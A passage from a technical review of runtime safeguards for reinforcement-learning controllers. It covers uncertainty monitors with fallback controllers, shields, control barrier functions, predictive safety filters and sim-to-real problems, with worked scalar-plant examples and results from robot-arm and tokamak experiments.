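They chose eight readings by comparing F1 scores, which combine the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Eight readings gave scores of 0.87 to 0.91. Three or fewer gave 0.67, the same score as raising an alarm in every run would get if half the runs failed.

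The fallback controller works through fixed phases of the task, with rules for when each begins and ends. It is slower than the learned policy. The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over three sets of 100 runs.

| Task | Networks | No switching | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 5 | 83.3% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| Lifting | 10 | 93.0% | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
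| Lifting | 15 | 92.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.7% |
| Pick-and-place | 5 | 63.7% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Pick-and-place | 10 | 69.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% | 86.4% |
| Pick-and-place | 15 | 83.0% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
| Vial insertion | 5 | 51.7% | 60.0% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Vial insertion | 10 | 55.0% | 67.3% | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Vial insertion | 15 | 42.0% | 68.0% | 64.3% | 59.7% |

Switching raised the success rate in every row, most of all in pick-and-place with five networks, where it rose from 63.7% to 98.3%. But Jones and colleagues do not report how often the backup took over or how often it succeeds alone. If the backup almost always succeeds at pick-and-place, a monitor that switched in most runs would produce much of the same gain. The success rates therefore show that the combination works, but not how well the variance identified the runs that needed help.

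The team also counted safety failures, in which the arm dropped an object or tilted it by more than 45 degrees. In vial insertion, a single network had such a failure in 62.3% of runs, compared with 22.7% to 34.7% for ensembles with switching. Jones and colleagues credit this improvement to using several networks and found that switching did not reduce safety failures further.

One reason is that the rack supports only the lower half of a vial, so a vial released at an angle topples out, and the backup cannot undo that. Another is that some vials ended up slightly misplaced without triggering an alarm, and the backup sometimes could not reset them. These undetected misplacements are failures with low uncertainty, like the growing oscillation in the scalar plant.

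Switching could also make failures more dangerous. In the lifting task, ensembles without a backup failed mostly by running out of time, which was harmless. With switching, the backup sometimes took over at a bad moment and tipped the object. Simplex logic checks whether the backup can handle the state in which it takes over, but variance does not measure this.

The team then ran pick-and-place on a physical arm without further training. The networks ran inside the simulator, which sent joint positions to the arm. The paper gives no success counts. The trial shows that the arm could carry out the commands, but it is weak evidence about how the variance would respond to real measurements or how reliably the backup would recover a failing run on the real arm.

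### Other signals and other fallbacks

Three other designs from 2026 use reinforcement learning, but none has been tested on hardware. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* proposes CALF-Wrapper.

| Design | Signal | Fallback | When the learned policy acts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power network (September) | Disagreement among critics | Optimisation program | At any step with a low signal |
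| Particle accelerator (June) | Distance from familiar beam profiles | Extremum seeking | At any step with a low signal |
| CALF-Wrapper (November) | Value predicted by one critic | Any controller that reaches the goal | When the value rises enough, or at random |

Zhang tested the power-network design on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points and 286 control variables. The fallback calculates the cheapest settings for the current time step that respect the network's limits. With the threshold set to miss 10% of the critical calibration states, the fallback took over in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the constraint violations that the learned policy caused in critical states beyond those of a reference policy. With the threshold set to miss 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of these violations.

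For comparison, using the fallback in a random 75.8% of episodes would remove about 75.8% of the extra violations, assuming it removes all of them wherever it takes over. The signal improves on that, but an operator would be running the conventional program most of the time. The test episodes included many unusual conditions, so the fallback should take over less often in ordinary operation.

Zhang also provides some of the best evidence that disagreement between critics can indicate harm as well as novelty. Four standard novelty detectors recognised unusual conditions about as well as the critics did (AUROCs of 0.967 to 0.977, against 0.971 to 0.986). But the critics' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward and 0.46 with the extra violations, while the correlations for the novelty detectors ranged from −0.22 to 0.11. The difference may arise because critics predict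 the consequences of an action. This supports a weaker form of Premise 3, about reward and limits rather than stability.

The fallback, an optimisation program, assumes that its network model and measurements are correct. Ageing cables could make the model wrong, and falsified sensor readings could affect the program as well as the policy. In those cases, the fallback may choose bad settings even if the alarm is right. The program also plans only one time step ahead, although the use of a battery in one hour affects the choices available in the next.

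A fallback that doesn't use a model avoids part of this problem. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) combines a learned policy with extremum seeking, which keeps making small changes to the settings and follows those that improve a measured score. Extremum seeking can adapt to a changed plant, but with 22 magnets to adjust it may be slow or settle on a poor solution. It therefore starts from the settings that the learned policy recommends, which saves time if they are nearly right. They may not be, because the system switches to extremum seeking when the policy may be unreliable.

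The monitor compresses each beam profile, 4,000 positions with four values each, into three numbers. A network learns this compression so that familiar profiles form a roughly Gaussian cloud around zero. The signal is the squared distance from the centre of the cloud, scaled by its spread:

d² = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m),

where z is the compressed profile, m is the centre and Σ is the covariance. Saxena and Scheinker use m = 0 and the identity matrix for Σ, so d is simply the length of z. In a simulation, they moved one magnet by up to a metre. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 for familiar profiles and 5 to 6 when the magnet had moved far.

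This shows that measurements can reveal a large change in the plant, but the beam had already become irregular by then. The team left tests of the complete switching controller to future work, so whether it would switch early enough to prevent beam loss is still unknown. They also trained the monitor on profiles near an expert's magnet settings, not on those from the policy's training, so a small distance does not show that the policy was trained on similar profiles.

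CALF-Wrapper chooses between the learned policy and the fallback without measuring uncertainty. It stores a reference value, which starts as the critic's prediction for the first state. If the critic's prediction for the current state exceeds the reference by at least a margin ν, the learned policy acts and that prediction becomes the new reference. Otherwise, the learned policy acts with probability pλᵗ and the fallback acts the rest of the time, where t is the step number, p is at most 1 and λ is below 1.

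The guarantee holds because the learned policy can act only a finite number of times. For example, if the first prediction is −10, the critic's output is capped at 0 and ν is 0.05, the prediction can pass the test at most 200 times. With p = 1 and λ = 0.99, the expected number of random turns is at most 100. After the learned policy's last turn, the fallback has permanent control and takes the plant to the goal. The argument works even if the critic's predictions are wrong. It also rules out endless switching, but not a rapid burst of it.

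The experiments covered two tasks with PPO policies and two with TD3 policies. The table gives results from 100 runs of the best-trained PPO policy on the cart task that starts with the pendulum hanging down. The three settings differ in how quickly the random turns die out.

| Controller | Average return | Runs that reached the goal | Steps controlled by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | −763 | 100% | 100% |
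| PPO alone | −625 | 92% | 0% |
| CALF-Wrapper, low trust in PPO | −481 | 100% | 84.8% |
| CALF-Wrapper, moderate trust | −411 | 100% | 78.7% |
| CALF-Wrapper, very high trust | −518 | 99% | 67.3% |

The combination earned more reward than either controller alone, but it did worse than the fallback alone when the policy was poorly trained. On a simulated underwater vehicle, the fallback alone averaged −660, while the combination averaged between −1,148 and −5,647 depending on the setting. At the highest trust setting, only 10% of runs reached the goal before the episode ended. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the vehicle will eventually reach the goal.

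The assumption about the fallback is also strong, because it requires the fallback to be able to reach the goal from every possible state. In the scalar plant, no controller can do this, because the actuator is too weak once |x| reaches 6. From x = 5, a single wrong command by the learned policy could push the plant out of the recoverable set, and the wrapper has no check to prevent it. The wrapper also does not prevent the plant from breaking safety limits on the way to the goal. Preventing that would require checking each action before it reaches the actuators.

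## Shields and other safety filters

A safety filter stays in the loop and corrects individual actions, whereas a fallback controller takes over the plant after an alarm, often for many steps. At every step, the filter predicts where the policy's proposed action would lead. If the result is acceptable, the action goes through; if not, the filter substitutes another, usually the closest acceptable one. Like Simplex logic, the filter treats every policy the same way and does not require an estimate of the policy's uncertainty.

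The next state must be recoverable as well as within limits. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this requirement as the basic problem of safety-critical control.

A safety filter depends on a model of the plant, not on Premises 1 to 3, which concern what uncertainty signals measure. A shift in the plant's dynamics can therefore make the filter fail too.

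### Shields built from a rule and a coarse model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues brought shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. A learned controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

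The engineer first writes these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) means the level always stays below 100. The engineer then models the plant with a finite number of states. This model can be coarse, as long as it includes everything the plant might do. For the tank, it needs the range of possible flows but not the relation between water level and energy use.

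A program then combines the rules and the model into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. At each step, the environment picks any flow that the model allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The program starts with all states that satisfy the rules and repeatedly removes those in which every setting could lead outside the set, until there are none left to remove. From the remaining states, the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever flows the model allows. During operation, the shield blocks any action that could lead outside this set.

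The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds at 2 litres a second add 6 litres, so a valve opened at 94 could bring the level to 100. The shield can sit before the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or sit after the policy and replace unsafe ones. The second arrangement also works with a policy that has finished training.

The guarantee holds only while the plant behaves as the model allows. If a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, so the guarantee no longer applies once such behaviour occurs. But a rise of 3 litres in one second would show that the model is wrong, much as a large one-step residual would. An operator who noticed it could close the valve at 96 litres, though this would break the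 rule about wear.

### Control barrier functions

A tank with two valve settings suits a finite model, but voltages and torques vary continuously. For such plants, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, describe the safe region with a function h that is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, their condition is

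dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1, this is the condition that Yu and colleagues monitored on simulated drones. Here it determines which actions the filter allows.

For many plants, dh/dt is a linear function of the action u. The filter can then solve a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

This is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. With a single condition and no actuator limits, a formula gives the answer directly. Ames, Xu and colleagues applied the method to cruise control, where keeping a safe distance is a hard condition and holding the driver's chosen speed is a soft one that the program may violate. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a later overview, defines h for this task as the distance to the car ahead minus the distance the following car covers in a set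 time.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a version for controllers that act in discrete steps:

h(x') ≥ ρh(x), with ρ between 0 and 1.

In the scalar plant x' = 1.2x + bu, suppose x must not exceed 1 and the actuator is limited to |u| ≤ 1. Let h = 1 − x be the distance to the limit. With ρ = 0.5, each step may use up at most half of that distance. At x = 0.8, h is 0.2, so the next state must be at most 0.9. A policy that saves energy proposes u = 0, which would lead to 0.96. With b = 1, the condition is 0.96 + u ≤ 0.9, so the closest acceptable action is u = −0.06.

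The table continues this calculation for a policy that always proposes zero. In the last two columns, the actuator has weakened to b = 0.2, but the filter still uses b = 1.

| Step | x, healthy plant | Filter's action | x, weakened plant | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | −0.060 | 0.800 | −0.060 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.130 | 0.948 | −0.164 |
| 2 | 0.950 | −0.165 | 1.105 | −0.273 |
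| 3 | 0.975 | −0.183 | 1.271 | −0.390 |

The healthy plant approaches the limit without passing it, but the weakened plant passes it on the second step and is then outside its recoverable set. An initial action of −0.3 would have kept the weakened plant at 0.9.

A filter with the wrong model can also fail without intervening. Under the original policy u = −0.9x, the state of the weakened plant moves 2% farther from zero at each step. At x = 0.99, the filter predicts a next state of 0.30 and accepts the action, but the actual next state is 1.01.

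According to the 2019 overview, if noise or model error pushes the plant out of the safe region, the barrier condition drives it back. But this recovery depends on the same model, and the table shows it failing. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to perturbed dynamics, though an engineer still has to know how large the perturbation could be.

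Even with a correct model, a filter enforces limits but does not provide closed-loop stability. The healthy plant in the table stays within its limit but never returns to its target. Filtering can also create new resting points (*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, 2020). For example, if a robot's goal lies behind a long wall, a filter that removes all motion towards the wall can leave the robot standing in front of it. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds separate stability guarantees to predictive filters, a different type that plans several steps ahead.

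### Predictive filters with a backup plan

Finding a suitable h is difficult for a complicated plant with limited actuators. Wabersich and Zeilinger avoid this problem in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) by planning during operation. At every step, their filter searches for a sequence of N actions that keeps the plant within its limits and brings it to a small region where a known controller is safe. Of these sequences, it chooses the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal. It applies that action and stores the rest of the plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it follows the stored one, and the known controller takes over when that plan ends.

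Suppose the healthy scalar plant is at x = 2, the known safe region is |x| ≤ 1, and plans have three steps. The policy proposes an input of zero, which would lead to x = 2.4. Two steps at full effort would then bring x down only to 1.26, so the filter rejects the proposal. Two such steps can reach the safe region from x = 2.22 at most, so the filter commands −0.18 to bring the plant there. With four-step plans, it would have accepted the proposal. With longer plans, the filter interferes less but takes more computing time.

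In their overview, Ames and colleagues build a barrier function h from a similar idea. Its value is the smallest safety margin the plant would have if a chosen backup manoeuvre, such as hard braking, began now. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares the states in which three backup-based designs leave the policy's actions unchanged.

The stored plan protects against a failed search but not against a wrong model. Wabersich and Zeilinger's simpler version requires every plan to stay where the model is accurate. Their full version allows for uncertainty by tightening the limits along the plan. The plant's true path lies within a tube around the planned one with a chosen probability, and the tube widens with each step, so later states need larger margins. Three years later, in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warned that small deviations from the model can make such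 a filter fail. Their remedy is a second optimisation problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works.

### What a margin costs

The barrier filter can also allow for model error. If the engineer knows that b is at least 0.2, the filter can require the condition to hold for every b from 0.2 to 1. At x = 0.8, it then commands −0.3. This keeps the weakened plant at 0.9 but pushes the healthy one back to 0.66.

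This greatly reduces performance if the plant works best near the limit, like a reactor that is most productive just below its maximum temperature. The table gives the highest position at which the filter allows a healthy plant to stay.

| Smallest b that the filter allows for | Highest position the healthy plant can hold |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |

The value in the last row drops sharply because an actuator with b = 0.1 cannot hold the plant anywhere beyond 0.5, so the safe region has to shrink. If the plant has to run at 0.8 to be useful, a filter that allows for b = 0.2 keeps it from running there, even though nothing is broken.

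Uncertainty estimates could in principle let a filter widen its safety margin only when necessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes filters that use ensembles of barrier functions or predictive models to represent epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics. But an ensemble that stays fixed after training can miss later changes in the plant, whether it is used in a filter or an alarm. The three earlier models of the scalar plant estimate b as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A filter that allows for all three still lets the weakened plant reach 1.10 on the second step.

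The one-step residual is more useful. After the first action in the barrier example, the weakened plant is at 0.948 instead of 0.9, which implies b = 0.2. A filter that adopted this estimate immediately would command −0.82 and hold the plant at 0.974. However, the first action was so small that a measurement error of 0.01 would change the estimate of b by 0.17, so a cautious filter would need a wide margin until larger actions improved the estimate.

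### An ensemble of reachability filters

Another use for several models is selecting among several filters. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai tested this in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (November 2025), with a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. Their filters come from reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which failure is unavoidable. The exact calculation is too slow for plants with many state variables, so they used reinforcement learning to train a value function V and a matching safe policy. V predicts the smallest safety margin that the safe policy will achieve from a given state, with less weight on the distant future. A value of zero or below means the policy will probably fail.

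A learned V can overestimate how well the safe policy will do. The team therefore ran the safe policy from 10,000 recorded states, measured how far V overestimated the result, and used conformal calibration to choose a correction q. The filter allows the ordinary controller's action if V − q is positive at the predicted next state. Otherwise, the safe policy acts.

The team trained five such filters from different random starting weights. The ensemble allows an action if any one of them does. If all five reject it, the safe policy with the highest corrected value acts. The team set the correction so that each filter's estimate should be too high in at most 6% of cases. The table shows the share of 50 trials in which the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

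| Controller | Trials with a violation |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46% |
| Filter 1 | 8% |
| Filter 2 | 22% |
| Filter 3 | 2% |
| Filter 4 | 4% |
| Filter 5 | 6% |
| Ensemble, choosing again at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble, keeping its first choice | 6% |

The unfiltered figure comes from a controller that the team had designed to ignore the other vehicles. Tabbara and colleagues write that the ensemble matched the best single filter, but their results show two violations for the ensemble and one for filter 3. There were too few trials to tell whether the two differ, since with two violations in 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The ensemble's clearer benefit is that it protects against relying on a bad filter. An engineer who had trained only filter 2 would have had 11 violations.

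The rule for combining the five filters is also permissive. If each filter's estimate were too high 6% of the time and their errors were independent, at least one estimate would be too high 27% of the time, so the guarantee for a single filter does not carry over to the ensemble. That guarantee also assumes that the states in operation are exchangeable with those used for calibration, and the team acknowledges that a new switching rule may break this assumption.

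Their second guarantee avoids both problems. The engineer runs the finished system in N new episodes, counts the k failures, and calculates a distribution for the probability that the next episode will be safe. With two failures in 50 episodes, its mean is 94%. The result holds for any combination rule, but only while the plant and starting conditions stay the same.

A larger correction did not reliably make the car safer. Filter 2 had the largest correction of the five filters and the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched to its safe policy too early, in states far from danger that were rare in that policy's training. A wide margin can therefore cause failures as well as reduce task performance if the safe policy is learned.

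### What an intervention rate counts

Operators can also monitor how often a filter intervenes. *Learning When to Act*, the May 2026 study whose pendulum results appeared earlier, reports this rate for several simulated systems. It studies run-time assurance, meaning safeguards that override an untrusted controller during operation. The policy chooses a force and how long to hold it, which on the cart-pole is between 0.04 and 0.32 seconds. If a linear model predicts that the pole will lean by more than 12 degrees at the end of the hold, the filter replaces the force with one from a conventional linear controller and shortens the hold to 0.04 seconds. It also intervenes if the cart gets too far from the centre.

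When the mass was 0.7 of its expected value, the filter replaced an average of 13.91% of the policy's decisions over 100 episodes with one trained policy, with a standard deviation between episodes of 6.09 percentage points. The backup controlled the cart for only about 3% of the time, because a replaced decision lasts 0.04 seconds and the average decision lasted about 0.2 seconds. The filtered system stayed stable, so the 13.91% is not a failure rate.

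The intervention rate was 0% at the expected mass and 0.81% at 1.3 times that mass. A rise in interventions can therefore reveal a change in the plant without any measure of uncertainty. But the rate rises only if the change brings the plant close to the filter's limit. For a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, the rate stayed below 0.2% at all three masses. The rate also depends on how the policy was trained. A cart-pole policy trained with randomly varied masses needed the backup for only 0.16% of decisions at 0.7 times the expected mass.

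When the backup intervenes often, the learned policy is hardly used. With a constant torque of a quarter of the motor's maximum pushing on the pendulum, the pendulum stayed up, but the backup made 88.54% of the decisions.

The study's proof applies only to a linear model with the expected mass and an actuator that stays within its limits. Under those conditions, each backup action keeps a Lyapunov function from rising. The results at other masses are therefore experimental. On the cart-pole, the filter's threshold is 12 degrees, the same angle at which an episode ends in failure, so there is no margin for a wrong prediction.

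### Training with the filter and then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a barrier filter during PPO training and remove it before deployment. For a robot whose velocity v is the action, let a be the gradient of h, the direction in which h rises fastest. The filter leaves v unchanged if a·v ≥ −αh. Otherwise it uses

v_safe = v + (−αh − a·v) a/‖a‖².

For example, if h is the distance to an obstacle in metres and α is 1 per second, a robot half a metre away may approach at no more than 0.5 metres a second. If the policy proposes approaching at 1 metre a second, the formula reduces the approach speed to 0.5 and leaves sideways motion unchanged. The training reward also penalises proposals that break the condition, with larger penalties for larger corrections, which encourages the policy to propose safe actions itself.

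The team tested each part of the method on a simulated robot that moved in two dimensions and had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used in training | Filter on in operation | No filter in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
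| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Without the penalty, the policy came to rely on the filter, and with the filter removed it did worse than a policy that had never had one. Alshiekh and colleagues warned in 2017 that if a shield corrects actions after the policy has chosen them, it must stay on after training, because the policy may never learn to avoid unsafe actions.

The full method largely solves this problem, but removing the filter still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Most of the unfiltered policy's safety seems to come from the penalty, since training with the penalty alone did almost as well. Training with the filter made a clearer difference when random disturbances were added to the robot's motion during training. The full method then succeeded in 91.7% of layouts without a filter running, compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. With the filter on, the full method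 still succeeded in 99.0%.

Yang and colleagues give several reasons for removing the filter. One is that many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step, and a humanoid robot may not have the computing power for this. This reason is weak for their own filter, which needs only the formula above. A better reason is that a filter relies on estimates of where the robot and the obstacles are, which are noisy in practice. A policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations, but a filter using a wrong position may make a harmful correction.

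They trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 metres high, which a policy trained without the method could not do. These demonstrations show that a policy can keep much of its safe behaviour without the filter. They do not show that the robot is safer that way, because the team reported no failure rates and did not run the same policy on the robot with the filter on.

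In simulation, where positions are exact, the filter prevented about six of every seven failures, so removing it is hard to justify unless tests on the real robot show that its corrections do more harm than good. In that case, the engineer can still run the filter in the background and count how often it would have changed an action. Noisy position estimates would cause some false counts, but these would not affect the robot's actions. A sustained rise in the count would warn the operator without any estimate of the policy's uncertainty.

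## From simulation to the real plant

The policy, the monitor and the fallback controller often come from the same simulator, so one wrong simulator assumption can degrade all three. Premise 6 requires them to keep working on the physical plant. Common simulator assumptions are that sensors and actuators respond instantly, that the plant never changes during a run, that sensor noise is independent from step to step, and that a failed run has no consequences.

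### A command that arrives late

Suppose commands to the healthy scalar plant take effect one step late. Under the policy u = −0.9x, the plant follows

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₁.

If each step multiplies the deviation by a constant z, then z² − 1.2z + 0.9 = 0. Both solutions are complex, so the plant oscillates, and their magnitude is √0.9, or about 0.95, so the swings shrink by about 5% a step. With two steps of delay, the equation becomes z³ − 1.2z² + 0.9 = 0. Its largest solutions have magnitude 1.14, so the swings grow by 14% a step, even though the actuator has its full strength and the policy is unchanged.

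The table gives this factor for the learned policy, the fallback u = −2x from the handover example, and a gentler controller. A small deviation grows if the factor is above 1.

| Plant | Learned policy, u = −0.9x | Fallback, u = −2x | Gentle controller, u = −0.4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no delay | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Healthy, one step of delay | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Healthy, two steps of delay | 1.14 | 1.44 | 0.91 |
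| Weakened to b = 0.2, no delay | 1.02 | 0.80 | 1.12 |

In a simulator without delay, the fallback works for both the healthy and the weakened actuator. With one step of delay, the fallback is unstable while the learned policy still works, so a false alarm would destabilize a working loop. An engineer who tests the fallback only in the policy's simulator, which has no delay, will miss this problem. No controller of the form u = −kx can handle both faults, because the weakened actuator needs k above 1 and the one-step delay needs k below 1.

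The delay also affects the monitors differently. Suppose the delay is two steps and a disturbance moves the plant from rest to x = 0.1. Disagreement among the three policies in the earlier ensemble stays within its normal range until step 17, when |x| first exceeds 1. The one-step residual is 0.9 times the change in x over the last two steps, and a CUSUM with the earlier settings raises an alarm at step 11. The alarm is correct and early, but switching to u = −2x would make the oscillation grow faster.

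Degrave and colleagues included the delays in their simulator for the Swiss tokamak. They modelled the sensors' filtering as a time delay plus random noise, and the power supplies as a fixed delay plus a voltage offset, with values taken from the machine's own data. This protects against the delays a team has measured, but the training doesn't cover delays that appear later, for example from an overloaded computer.

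### Actuators, drift and noise

Simulated actuators usually execute the policy's commands. At DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, several coils share power supplies through a panel that engineers can rewire between experiments. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) were the first to apply reinforcement learning to magnetic control there. They modelled the supplies in detail and restricted each controller to one wiring of the panel. If the panel were wired differently, commands could go to the wrong coils even though the first observation looked normal. Disagreement computed from that observation would give no warning, but the residual at the next step might.

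A simulation can vary the plant between runs and still assume that it never changes during a run. Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between simulated runs, but held each value constant within a run. They did not give the policy these values, because the real machine cannot measure them directly. The policy was therefore trained on many different plasmas, but these three properties never changed while it was in control, and a runtime alarm is meant to detect that kind of change.

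Real plants also change between runs. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) warn that tokamaks drift and that uncontrolled conditions, such as the state of the vessel wall, affect results. They cite a campaign at the European tokamak JET in which a rise in plasma current of about 15% increased the share of runs with a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, from about 20% to 50%. Changes like these also invalidate an alarm's calibration.

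Independent noise is a convenient assumption because it averages out. Subbotin and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the simulated sensors at every step, with a spread estimated from real signals. But a sensor can also have a constant offset. If the scalar plant's sensor reads 0.1 too high, the policy brings the plant to rest at x = −0.129 while the sensor reads −0.029, so the true deviation is more than four times the measured one. Disagreement among the three policies is only 0.002, and the residual stays at 0.02, which is too small to accumulate in the earlier CUSUM.

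Persistent noise can also cause false alarms in monitors that wait for several high readings in a row. If each normal reading has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, the chance that eight given consecutive readings all cross it is about four in 100 billion. If 5% of normal readings still cross the threshold but each high reading has an 80% chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to about 1%. A monitor tuned on independent simulated noise could therefore raise many false alarms on a real sensor whose errors persist.

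### Failures are cheap only in simulation

Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of their simulator in parallel and trained a controller in one to three days. Whenever a simulated plasma broke a limit, the run ended and a new one began. Policies trained this way get no practice beyond those limits, where the real plant may still be recoverable. Disagreement should be high in such states because training did not cover them, but an alarm there leaves less time to act.

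Calibration suffers more in the move to a real plant, because it needs many failures and a real plant allows few runs. Checking a 10% miss rate takes 29 failures, which a simulator can produce in minutes. Wang and colleagues ran only nine shots (short plasma runs in a tokamak) in their whole experiment, and they spent two of them fixing an old software fault. An engineer can calibrate on simulated failures instead, but the miss rate then applies only to plants that fail the way the simulator does.

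### Agreement on the simulator's mistakes

Ensemble members trained in the same simulator can agree even where it is wrong. Engineers often randomise the simulator to make the policy more robust, a method called domain randomisation. In the scalar plant, this can remove useful disagreement among the members.

The three earlier policies, u = −0.9x + cr, where r is the latest residual, trained only on b = 1 and learned different values of c, so they disagreed when the actuator weakened. If the engineer instead varies b between 0.2 and 1 in training, all three could learn c = −0.5. They would then agree perfectly, and the agreement would be justified because this value keeps the loop stable at b = 0.2.

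With a one-step delay, however, the loop becomes unstable. The residual is again non-zero, and the policies respond as they would to a weak actuator. Deviations grow by 21% a step, although the simpler policy u = −0.9x would have kept the loop stable. All three members still agree. Randomising one property made the controller worse at handling a change in another and removed the disagreement that could have revealed that change.

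The residual still reacts, but its alarm threshold may have to rise. If an engineer calibrates the threshold on the randomised plants, residuals as large as those from the weakened actuator count as normal. Training on a wider range of conditions therefore makes unfamiliar conditions rarer but harder to recognise. Training critics to disagree on altered data, as Danesh and colleagues did, preserves the warning but does not make the policy more robust.

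Another option is to keep the policy away from conditions that the simulator models badly. Degrave and colleagues ended a simulated run with a penalty when the plasma entered such conditions. The policy learned to avoid them, so it needed no alarm for those simulator errors. This works only for errors that engineers already know about.

### Measured effects of randomisation

The tokamak experiments give some evidence that randomisation improves robustness. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to plan the rampdown, in which operators reduce the plasma's current and energy before ending a shot. A learned model of the plasma served as the simulator. In one shot, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall was slightly wrong, the plasma's vertical instability grew much faster than planned, and the shot ended in a disruption. The team then added random gap errors to training. Later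 shots had similar gap errors without a similar rise in the instability.

Subbotin and colleagues compared two ways of varying the plasma in simulation. Their first generation of controllers trained on plasmas that cooled during each run. When one of these controllers met stronger heating than in its reference shot, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The second generation of controllers trained on measured temperature and density profiles, each scaled by a random factor of up to 4. With these controllers, the plasma did not visibly move when the heating varied. The comparison is imperfect because the two generations also used different reference shots and sensor sets.

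In a newer DIII-D study, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that receives 114 magnetic signals. To simulate sensor failures, they blanked out a random 30% of the signals in each simulated run. The policy receives no list of the missing signals. In DIII-D experiments, 33 of the 114 were out of use.

In simulation with the real set of broken sensors, the policy's average error in the plasma's shape was 4.1 centimetres. A policy trained for exactly that set of failures had an error of 3.4. Blanking out only 10% of the signals in training gave a worse error of 5.4. Blanking out 50% gave 3.9, slightly better than the first policy's 4.1, but control was less reliable. On some shapes, the policy lost the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, and the standard deviation of the X-point error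 across shapes rose from 1.6 to 15.4 centimetres.

However, the paper also reports an average error of 4.0 centimetres for a policy that it describes as trained without blanking and tested on the same broken sensors. If that description is right, much of the robustness came from another part of the training.

Each of these three experiments used a single policy at a time, so none could measure the loss of disagreement. The obvious test is to train one ensemble with randomisation and one without, then compare their control and disagreement on plants inside and outside the randomised range. The scalar example shows how randomisation can remove disagreement, but not how often this happens in large networks.

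### Two simulators and one tokamak

Sorokin and colleagues tested their policy in its training simulator, in a second, independently built simulator and on DIII-D itself. The table gives the average X-point error in centimetres. The last column shows the conventional controller's error. For this comparison, they ran that controller only in the second simulator.

| Test | Training simulator | Second simulator | DIII-D | Conventional controller, second simulator |
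|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding one shape | 1.03 | 2.76 | 6.91 | 1.04 |
| X-point sweep, first position | 1.47 | 2.50 | 2.80 | 1.42 |
| X-point sweep, second position | 2.08 | 2.63 | 4.15 | 2.76 |

The error of 6.91 centimetres did not appear in either simulator, so testing in a second simulator, though good practice, would have given false reassurance. The average shape error would also have hidden the problem, because in the same test it was lower on the real machine (3.41 centimetres) than in either simulator (4.02 and 4.50 centimetres).

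Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the real magnetic sensors have a constant offset. The conventional system reconstructs the plasma's shape with software calibrated to compensate for such offsets, while the learned policy reads the raw signals. The team has not confirmed this explanation, but if it is right, this is a real case of the offset in the scalar example. The plasma kept its intended type of boundary throughout, so the error reduced accuracy but not stability.

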